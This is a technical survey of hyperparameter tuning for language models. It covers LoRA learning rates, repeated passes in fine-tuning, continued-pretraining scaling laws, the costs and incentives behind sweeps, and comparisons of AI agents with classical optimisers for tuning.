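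The factor also depends on $\alpha$. Under Adam, halving $\alpha$ and doubling the learning rate of $B$ leaves training unchanged, so a different $\alpha$ requires a different ratio. This probably explains why results on rank seem to conflict. With $\alpha$ fixed at 32, the best rate changed by less than a factor of two between ranks 4 and 512. Lee and colleagues set $\alpha$ equal to the rank, and their best rate was 5.6 times as high at rank 4 as at rank 256. *Learning Rate Scaling across LoRA Ranks and Transfer to Full Finetuning* gives a mathematical framework for predicting such shifts.

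Results from Lee and colleagues give a rough check of the rule. They trained Llama-2-7B with LoRA on a coding dataset, using batches of 128. The model scored 29.4% at TULU's rate of 0.00002 and 35.7% at ten times that rate. The best score was 36.7%, at 0.00063, but the next rate they tried, 0.0011, gave only 13.1%. The rule is therefore a good starting point for a sweep at this size. Keeping the full fine-tuning rate lowers the score considerably, while going much higher than the rule suggests without testing risks a collapse in performance.

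### LoRA variants with a tuned learning rate

Researchers have proposed dozens of improvements to LoRA. PiSSA, for example, builds the starting values of $A$ and $B$ from the strongest components of $W$, and its paper reported about 10% better accuracy on school mathematics problems. Lee and colleagues examined 64 papers on such variants and found that 46 reported results at a single learning rate. Only one of the 64 tuned learning rate and batch size and also compared ranks.

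One study compared plain LoRA with nine variants on models of 0.6 to 13 billion parameters, trying learning rates spaced a factor of 1.8 apart. On mathematics with the smallest model, the scores of all ten methods, averaged over three runs, were within 0.84 percentage points of each other. Across the other models and tasks, the gaps were mostly below two points. The best learning rates differed much more, with LoRA's about 18 times the lowest among the variants.

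The results for Gemma-3-1B with batches of 64 show how a fixed rate can mislead:

| Learning rate | LoRA accuracy | PiSSA accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 0.00002 | 9.1% | 13.7% |
| 0.0002 | 17.5% | 20.7% |
| 0.00063 | 20.5% | 19.1% |
| 0.0011 | 19.8% | 15.5% |

PiSSA appears to be 50% better than LoRA at a learning rate of 0.00002, but LoRA is clearly ahead at 0.0011. When each method uses its own best learning rate, PiSSA reaches 20.7% and LoRA 20.5%, a difference smaller than the spread between random seeds.

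Lee and colleagues link the differences in best learning rate to the curvature of the loss. At the start of training, the curvature is about ten times as high for PiSSA as for LoRA, and PiSSA's best rate is about a tenth of LoRA's. The relationship is less exact for other variants, one of which has up to 100 times LoRA's curvature but a best rate only 18 times lower.

Wen and colleagues found the same problem with new optimizers. The evidence here is just as convincing for the variants tested, but it doesn't rule out gains from others. Lee and colleagues mention one, LoRA-One, whose own paper reported an advantage of about 2% after a thorough learning-rate sweep.

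Their grid also tests the rules for adjusting the learning rate when the batch size changes. When the batch grew eightfold, from 16 to 128, the best learning rate rose 3.2-fold for four of the five methods and 5.6-fold for plain LoRA. The square-root rule predicts a 2.8-fold rise and the linear rule an eightfold rise, so the square-root rule is the better first guess for most of these methods. The paper nevertheless describes the best rate as rising in proportion to the batch size, as in the linear rule for SGD.

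### More than four passes

The largest challenge to a fine-tuning rule concerns the number of passes over the training data. Kopiczko, Vaze and colleagues (2026), in *Data Repetition Beats Data Scaling in Long-CoT Supervised Fine-Tuning*, trained models on long worked solutions written by other models. Every run in the table took 51,200 steps with one example per batch, so runs with more passes used fewer different examples. The table's scores are average accuracy on competition mathematics and graduate-level science questions.

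| Passes | Examples | Olmo3-7B | Qwen3-8B | Qwen3-4B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 51,200 | 17.2% | 15.0% | 8.4% |
| 4 | 12,800 | 27.6% | 25.4% | 21.8% |
| 8 | 6,400 | 36.5% | 33.4% | 29.1% |
| 16 | 3,200 | 38.5% | 37.6% | 25.7% |
| 32 | 1,600 | 38.8% | 36.2% | 22.9% |
| 128 | 400 | 38.4% | 30.4% | 12.4% |

Every model would have scored at least seven points lower if training had stopped at four passes. Kopiczko and colleagues chose the learning rate on the single-pass run, which should have favoured that run, so the result is stronger than it looks. They suggest stopping when the model predicts nearly every token of its training data correctly, which happened after 8 to 32 passes. Validation loss was already rising by then, so stopping when it began to rise would have ended training too early.

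Much of the gain from repeated passes may come from the model learning to finish its answers, since an unfinished answer scores nothing. Olmo3-7B completed only 24% of its answers within the limit of 30,000 tokens after one pass, compared with 89% after 32 passes. The benefit could therefore be much smaller for tasks with short answers. Kopiczko and colleagues also tested only a batch size of one.

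Repeating examples is useful when the number of training steps is limited, but it is not a reason to discard good examples, because more data still helped when the number of passes stayed the same. Trained on mathematics solutions from a stronger teacher model, Olmo3-7B scored 26.1% after 16 passes over 400 examples and 35.5% after 16 passes over 1,600.

The Granite results suggest that the right number of passes also depends on the batch size. Scores were best after two to three passes with batches of 128, which matches the usual rule, but after more than ten with batches of 7,680.

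### Continued pretraining

Continued pretraining lies between fine-tuning and training from scratch. A team takes a finished model and trains it on billions more tokens of ordinary text, often with extra mathematics or code. *Predictable Scaling Laws of Optimal Hyperparameters for LLM Continued Pre-training*, from June 2026, offers a fitted law for this case. It first asks how much compute a new model would need to reach the old model's current loss on the new data. If the loss follows $L(C) = L_0 + aC^{-\gamma}$, that amount is

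$$C_{\text{pre}} = \left(\frac{a}{L_{\text{init}}-L_0}\right)^{1/\gamma}$$

where $L_{\text{init}}$ is the current loss and $L_0$, $a$ and $\gamma$ are fitted constants. Adding the compute of the planned run gives a total, from which the law predicts the learning rate and batch size.

The paper tested the predictions on a model with eight billion parameters and a mixture-of-experts model with three billion active ones, each trained on 55 billion tokens. These are the average benchmark scores:

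| Change from the predicted settings | 8 billion | 3 billion active |
|---|---|---|
| None | 51.3 | 57.9 |
| Smaller batch (a third of the prediction) | 51.0 | 56.4 |
| Larger batch (about twice the prediction) | 51.1 | 57.7 |
| Learning rate 40% lower | 51.0 | 57.6 |
| Learning rate 10 or 5 times higher | 47.6 | 50.8 |

The middle batch size did best for both models, but the learning rate wasn't retuned for the other batch sizes. Most of the differences are also tiny. For the larger model, a sixfold range of batch sizes changed the average by only 0.3 points, which is too little to show which size is best.

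The clearest result is that raising the learning rate a lot did serious harm, while lowering it slightly did almost none. This agrees with the advice to keep the rate low when the model has already learned a lot.

The law comes from runs on models with 100 million and 500 million active parameters, at three learning rates and three batch sizes. For the eight-billion-parameter model, it predicted a batch size of 768 and a learning rate of 0.00005, although the small runs used batch sizes no larger than 256 and learning rates no lower than 0.0001. The paper presents the law as a way to avoid the nine runs that a full grid of three learning rates and three batch sizes would need on the large model, but its checks covered seven different settings on that model.

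## Why the rules are rarely tested, and what would make testing cheaper

The law for continued pretraining is meant to save a team nine runs on a large model. Many papers report fewer than nine. There are four plausible explanations: sweeps cost too much, their results soon go out of date, nobody gains much by publishing them, and a better value would hardly help. The evidence for these explanations is uneven, and some of it is opinion.

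### What researchers report doing

In *Survey of machine-learning experimental methods at NeurIPS2019 and ICLR2020*, Bouthillier and Varoquaux (2020) asked authors at the two conferences how they ran their experiments. About 36% of the NeurIPS authors and 49% of the ICLR authors replied. According to Varoquaux's online summary, the vast majority of those who ran experiments tuned hyperparameters, and most tuned their baselines too. Almost half of those who tuned did it by hand, and most of the others used grid search. They typically tuned three to five hyperparameters with fewer than 50 runs, although a full grid of three hyperparameters at four values each takes 64.

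Later counts cover narrower fields. *Investigating Reproducibility in Deep Learning-Based Software Fault Prediction* (2024) looked at about 56 articles on predicting which code contains bugs. Of these, 41 discussed tuning their own model, 14 gave the ranges they had searched and four gave the best values. None gave the best values for the baselines. *(Mis)Fitting* (2025), a survey of more than 50 papers on scaling laws, found that the papers often left out details needed to repeat the work. Lee and colleagues found that 46 of 64 LoRA papers used a single learning rate. There seems to be no such count for language-model pretraining as a whole.

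### Cost

Trying every combination of five hyperparameters at five values each takes $5^5 = 3{,}125$ runs. For Step Law, Li and colleagues trained 3,700 models on roughly 100 trillion tokens in total, which took nearly one million hours on Nvidia H800 GPUs and cost more than a million dollars. Even so, their main grid varied only learning rate and batch size, at eight values each, and kept weight decay, $\beta_2$ and warmup fixed. Testing those three at five values each would multiply the cost by 125.

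Cost therefore explains why nobody has tested the rules thoroughly on large models, but it is a weaker explanation for small ones. Training a model with 150 million parameters on 3 billion tokens takes about $2.7 \times 10^{18}$ operations. At the speed SmolLM3's GPUs achieved, about $7.2 \times 10^{17}$ operations per hour each, that is just under four GPU-hours. A test of the square-root rule with three batch sizes, six learning rates and three seeds would take 54 runs, or about 200 GPU-hours. This would cost about 400 dollars, assuming a price of two dollars per GPU-hour. Small models often use the hardware less efficiently, but most research groups could afford even twice that amount.

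Bouthillier and Varoquaux think high computing costs are the most likely reason for the simple methods they found, but this is their interpretation of the answers. Hasebrook, Morsbach and colleagues (2022), in *Why Do Machine Learning Practitioners Still Use Manual Tuning?*, note that practitioners mostly use simpler search methods even though more advanced ones, such as Bayesian optimization, need fewer runs. This counts against the cost explanation, because if compute were the only obstacle, people short of it should be the first to switch to the advanced methods.

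### Results that go out of date

A sweep's result holds for one optimizer, dataset and scale, and often for one setting of everything else. *The Optimizer Is the Agent* (2026) has a small example from an AI agent that tuned NanoGPT, a compact language-model program. Halving the batch size helped only when the agent also cut the learning rate from 0.04 to 0.027 and lengthened the final decay slightly. With the old values, the smaller batch would have been worse than the original setup. (The square-root rule would have given a learning rate of 0.028.)

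The ranking of optimizers can also change with run length. Wen and colleagues found that Muon was best in shorter runs, but Kron and Soap did better at 160 tokens per parameter. A team that had tested optimizers at 20 tokens per parameter would have had to test them again. Schaipp fitted the same loss formula to two collections of runs and got quite different constants for the effect of model size, possibly because the larger models in one collection were trained with a different $\beta_2$ from the smaller ones.

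So there is good evidence that results go out of date, but it is only a guess that this discourages people from running sweeps, since none of these studies tested that. Some findings also last longer than others. In Schaipp's two collections, the best batch size grew with the token budget at a similar rate, even though the other constants differed. A study that measures how the optimum changes is therefore likely to stay useful longer than one that reports a single best value.

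### Incentives and secrecy

Published results come mostly from attempts that worked. METR (2026), a group that evaluates AI systems, studied the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model to a target loss as fast as possible. Between May 2024 and March 2026, 36 contributors set 77 records and cut the time from 45 minutes to 1.43 minutes. The history lists every successful change but none of the failed ones, so readers can't tell from it how many attempts a success took.

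*Auto Research with Specialist Agents Develops Effective and Non-Trivial Training Recipes* (Ning, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes 1,197 trials that AI agents ran on three small training tasks, all of which were logged. Only 45 trials improved on the best result so far. Another 592 ran properly but brought no improvement, and the rest crashed or broke a limit on size, time or accuracy. If the researchers had published only the successes, they would have left out more than 96% of the trials.

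Researchers who propose a new method also have little reason to tune the method they want to beat. Of the articles on fault prediction, a quarter gave search ranges for their own model and only 6% gave them for the baselines. Wen and colleagues write that rigorous and fair tuning is "still not the norm, but rather the exception" in research on optimizers. Both observations fit this explanation, but neither shows the researchers' motives, and tuning several baselines also takes more compute than tuning one model.

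The evidence that secrecy explains the lack of testing is weaker still. Large labs usually publish final values without the sweeps behind them, and Godbole and colleagues complain about the same habit in papers. It's reasonable to suspect that labs have many unpublished sweeps, but outsiders can't count them, and some of the missing sweeps may never have been run.

### What a better value is worth

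If the optimum is broad, as DeepSeek's sweeps suggest, a careful search gains little. *Auto Researching, not hyperparameter tuning* (Xiaoyi Li, 2026; not part of the Step Law group) offers limited support for this. In more than 10,000 agent-run experiments on detecting collisions in dashcam video, the choice of architecture explained 94% of the variation in performance, and hyperparameters within an architecture explained only 6%. But the architectures included pretrained networks that suited video very badly. A language-model team choosing between similar transformers has much less to gain from architecture, so tuning would account for a larger share.

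The loss gaps that Li and colleagues measured for published formulas, at one billion parameters and 100 billion tokens, allow a more direct test. The refitted Chinchilla formula puts the loss of a model of that size and run length at

$$L = 1.8172 + \frac{482.01}{(10^9)^{0.3478}} + \frac{2085.43}{(10^{11})^{0.3658}} \approx 1.817 + 0.357 + 0.197 = 2.372$$

Settings that are 0.925% worse add about 0.022 to the loss. A team can offset that by training on 38% more tokens, which shrinks the last term from 0.197 to 0.175. Or it can shrink the middle term by training a model with 20% more parameters, which takes 20% more compute.

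Suppose a team tests five learning rates, three batch sizes and two weight decays on the 150-million-parameter model above. The 30 runs take about 113 GPU-hours. Suppose also that the sweep removes the whole loss gap and that its result carries over to the large model after a correction for scale. If closing the gap would otherwise take a fraction $f$ more compute, the sweep saves more compute than it uses once the main run takes more than $113/f$ GPU-hours. The last column assumes the gap would otherwise be closed with a larger model, the remedy that needs less compute.

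| Source of the settings | Loss above the best | Extra compute, longer training | Extra compute, larger model | Main run at which the sweep pays (GPU-hours) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Step Law | 0.094% | 3% | 2% | 6,200 |
| Porian and colleagues | 0.371% | 13% | 7% | 1,500 |
| Bjorck and colleagues | 0.925% | 38% | 20% | 560 |
| DeepSeek LLM | 0.926% | 38% | 20% | 560 |
| Kaplan and colleagues | 0.951% | 39% | 21% | 550 |

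The main run takes about 830 GPU-hours, or about $1,700. The sweep is therefore worth its cost for a team that starts from one of the last three laws, but not for one that starts from the first two. The comparison favours Step Law because of its learning-rate schedule, so the real gaps may be smaller. If the small model's settings have only an even chance of carrying over, every figure in the last column doubles.

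Seed noise also makes the rules hard to test. The gap for Step Law is only about 0.002 in loss. With a seed noise of 0.008, showing a difference that small at two standard errors would take about 100 runs of each setting, so a sweep of 30 single runs can't detect it. Detecting the gap for the law from Porian and colleagues would take about seven runs of each setting.

The argument that tuning saves too little doesn't hold for large runs. SmolLM3's main run took 276,480 GPU-hours, so saving 2% would free enough compute for more than 40 such sweeps. The saving is larger if the model's size is fixed. By the same formula, closing a 0.25% loss gap in SmolLM3 would take a 6% larger model, which is close to the earlier estimate of 5% more compute. At a fixed three billion parameters, it would take about 55% more training, because more data lowers the loss so little by that stage, though the 55%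 figure is a rough extrapolation. The argument also fails when the copied settings are far from the optimum. The GPT-3 recipe that Wen and colleagues retuned needed up to twice the compute. With a gap that large, a sweep saves as much compute as it uses once the main run is as long as the sweep.

Reusing the result changes the balance as well. Chen, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *A-Train*, write the net saving from a search as

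$$G = \sum_{u}\left[T_{\text{ref}}(u) - T_\star(u)\right] - \sum_k T_k$$

where $T_{\text{ref}}(u)$ and $T_\star(u)$ are the times that future run $u$ takes with the old and the new program, and $T_k$ is the time for each test during the search. Their AI agents rewrote whole fine-tuning programs, which is more than tuning. In one case the tests took 23 GPU-hours, and the savings repaid them after 15 runs on long documents or 28 runs on code. This leaves out about 100 dollars in fees for the agent.

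By the same reasoning, the million GPU-hours used for Step Law were worthwhile for the field but perhaps not for the group that used them. Step Law saves about 18% of a run's compute compared with a law that is 0.93% off, so people must use it for about 5.5 million GPU-hours of training, or some 6,600 runs of the size tested, to save as much compute as it took. Few groups train that much at that scale, but all of them together might. This may be the best argument that incentives matter, because one group supplies the compute for the test and everyone else gets most of the benefit.

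### Fewer runs for the same law

The usual fit for the best batch size uses only the winner of each sweep, while Schaipp's three-term formula also uses the losing runs.

To see how much this saves, Schaipp took the 246 results from Step Law's data and randomly kept only a few batch sizes for each pair of model size and token budget:

| Batch sizes kept | Results used | Law from Schaipp's formula | Law from the winners only |
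|---|---|---|---|
| All | 246 | $0.67\,D^{0.566}$ | $6.29\,D^{0.468}$ |
| Three | 102 | $0.48\,D^{0.580}$ | $8.59\,D^{0.455}$ |
| Two | 68 | $0.84\,D^{0.555}$ | $2{,}853\,D^{0.210}$ |
| One | 34 | $5.92\,D^{0.475}$ | $3.61\,D^{0.514}$ |

Step Law sets the batch size, in tokens, at $0.58\,D^{0.571}$, where $D$ is the number of training tokens. With only two batch sizes per sweep, or 28% of the results, Schaipp's formula still comes close to Step Law. At 10 trillion training tokens, it gives a batch of about 14 million tokens, compared with 15 million from Step Law. The fit to the winners gives 1.5 million, which is ten times too low. Both methods fail with one batch size per sweep.

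This is a real saving, but each of the 246 results is the best of a learning-rate sweep, so even 68 results take several hundred runs. Schaipp also tested the method on a finished dataset, where the right answer was known. A team starting from nothing has to choose its two batch sizes in advance, and two that are close together would probably give less information about the curve than a random pair.

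### Public collections of sweeps

Schaipp could do this work without training any models because Li and colleagues had released their measurements, but Besiroglu and colleagues had to reconstruct part of the Chinchilla data. Wen and colleagues have released their code and run logs, and Ning and colleagues have released their trial records, including the failures. Schaipp also used a second collection, from the OpenEuroLLM project, which was not yet public when the paper appeared.

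Old runs are only useful if someone recorded their settings properly. Of the 10,469 dashcam experiments, only 1,337 had complete, machine-readable configuration records, mainly because the format changed during the project. *(Mis)Fitting* proposes a checklist for scaling-law papers that covers hyperparameters, the number and size of models, and the method used to fit the law. Filling it in takes almost no work compared with the runs.

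### AI agents that run the experiments

In March 2026, Karpathy let an AI agent improve the training code of a small language model for two days. The agent edited the code, trained the model for a few minutes and kept the change if the validation loss fell. One GPU could run about 12 such experiments an hour. Kahn (2026) reports in *‘The Karpathy Loop’* that the agent ran about 700 experiments and found 20 useful changes. Together, these changes made training 11% faster on a larger but still small model, reducing the time from 2.02 hours to 1.80 according to *The Dawn of Autonomous ML*.

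The speedup on the larger model is the most convincing evidence, because it shows that the gains were not all due to luck or specific to the small model. It doesn't show which of the 20 changes mattered. Selecting settings by a single number measured after a few minutes also favours those that learn fast early on, and the best learning rate for a short run is often too high for a long one.

Critics objected that AutoML, the older practice of automated tuning, already did much of this. Karpathy replied that one of its main branches, automated architecture search, was far weaker than an agent that can write any code and learn from earlier experiments. *Can LLMs Beat Classical Hyperparameter Optimization Algorithms?* (Ferreira, Wobbe and colleagues, 2026) tested this on Karpathy's own task, a model with about 50 million parameters. The researchers ran each method with three seeds, each time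 allowing 24 hours of training on one GPU in five-minute runs. Some methods could change only 14 listed hyperparameters, while others could rewrite the code. The starting settings gave a loss of about 0.991 bits per byte.

| Method | Best loss (average) | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| Agent, 14 hyperparameters (Qwen3.5-27B) | 0.9904 | 0.0002 |
| Random search | 0.9873 | 0.0021 |
| Agent, free to edit code (Qwen3.5-27B) | 0.9814 | 0.0046 |
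| CMA-ES, a classical algorithm | 0.9785 | 0.0036 |
| Agent, free to edit code (Claude Opus 4.6) | 0.9770 | 0.0027 |
| TPE, a classical algorithm | 0.9768 | 0.0019 |
| CMA-ES with Qwen3.5-27B | 0.9763 | 0.0005 |
| CMA-ES with Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.9739 | 0.0012 |

The agent limited to hyperparameters did worse than random search because it hardly moved from its starting point. Ferreira and colleagues conclude that classical algorithms beat agents, but the best code-editing agent was only 0.0002 behind TPE, far less than the variation between seeds. The hybrid in the last two rows did best. CMA-ES proposed every trial, and in 30% of them a language model was given the algorithm's internal state and could change the proposal. Raising that share to 80% made the result much worse.

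The comparison is fair, but it covers only one task and very short runs. It also leaves out the language models' inference time, and newer models may do better. For tuning a fixed list of hyperparameters, a classical algorithm is still the obvious first choice, perhaps with a language model suggesting some of the trials.

Agents can also tune too much. Chen and colleagues found that theirs spent much of the search adjusting hyperparameters for easy gains that might not help on other data, so they had a separate program set the learning rate, its schedule and the number of steps. In the NanoGPT speedrun, METR counted four records with an agent as co-contributor by April 2026 and rated all four as shallow to moderate improvements. But one of those agents found a setting that the compiled code had been ignoring for months, and this kind of error can spoil a sweep without anyone noticing.

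These agents searched for better results rather than testing rules. Each change built on the last successful one, so their trials aren't a sweep that varies only the batch size or learning rate. An agent could also run a planned grid, retune at each batch size and repeat the best settings with new seeds. That would save researchers' time and leave a complete log, but the 54-run test of the square-root rule would still take 200 GPU-hours.
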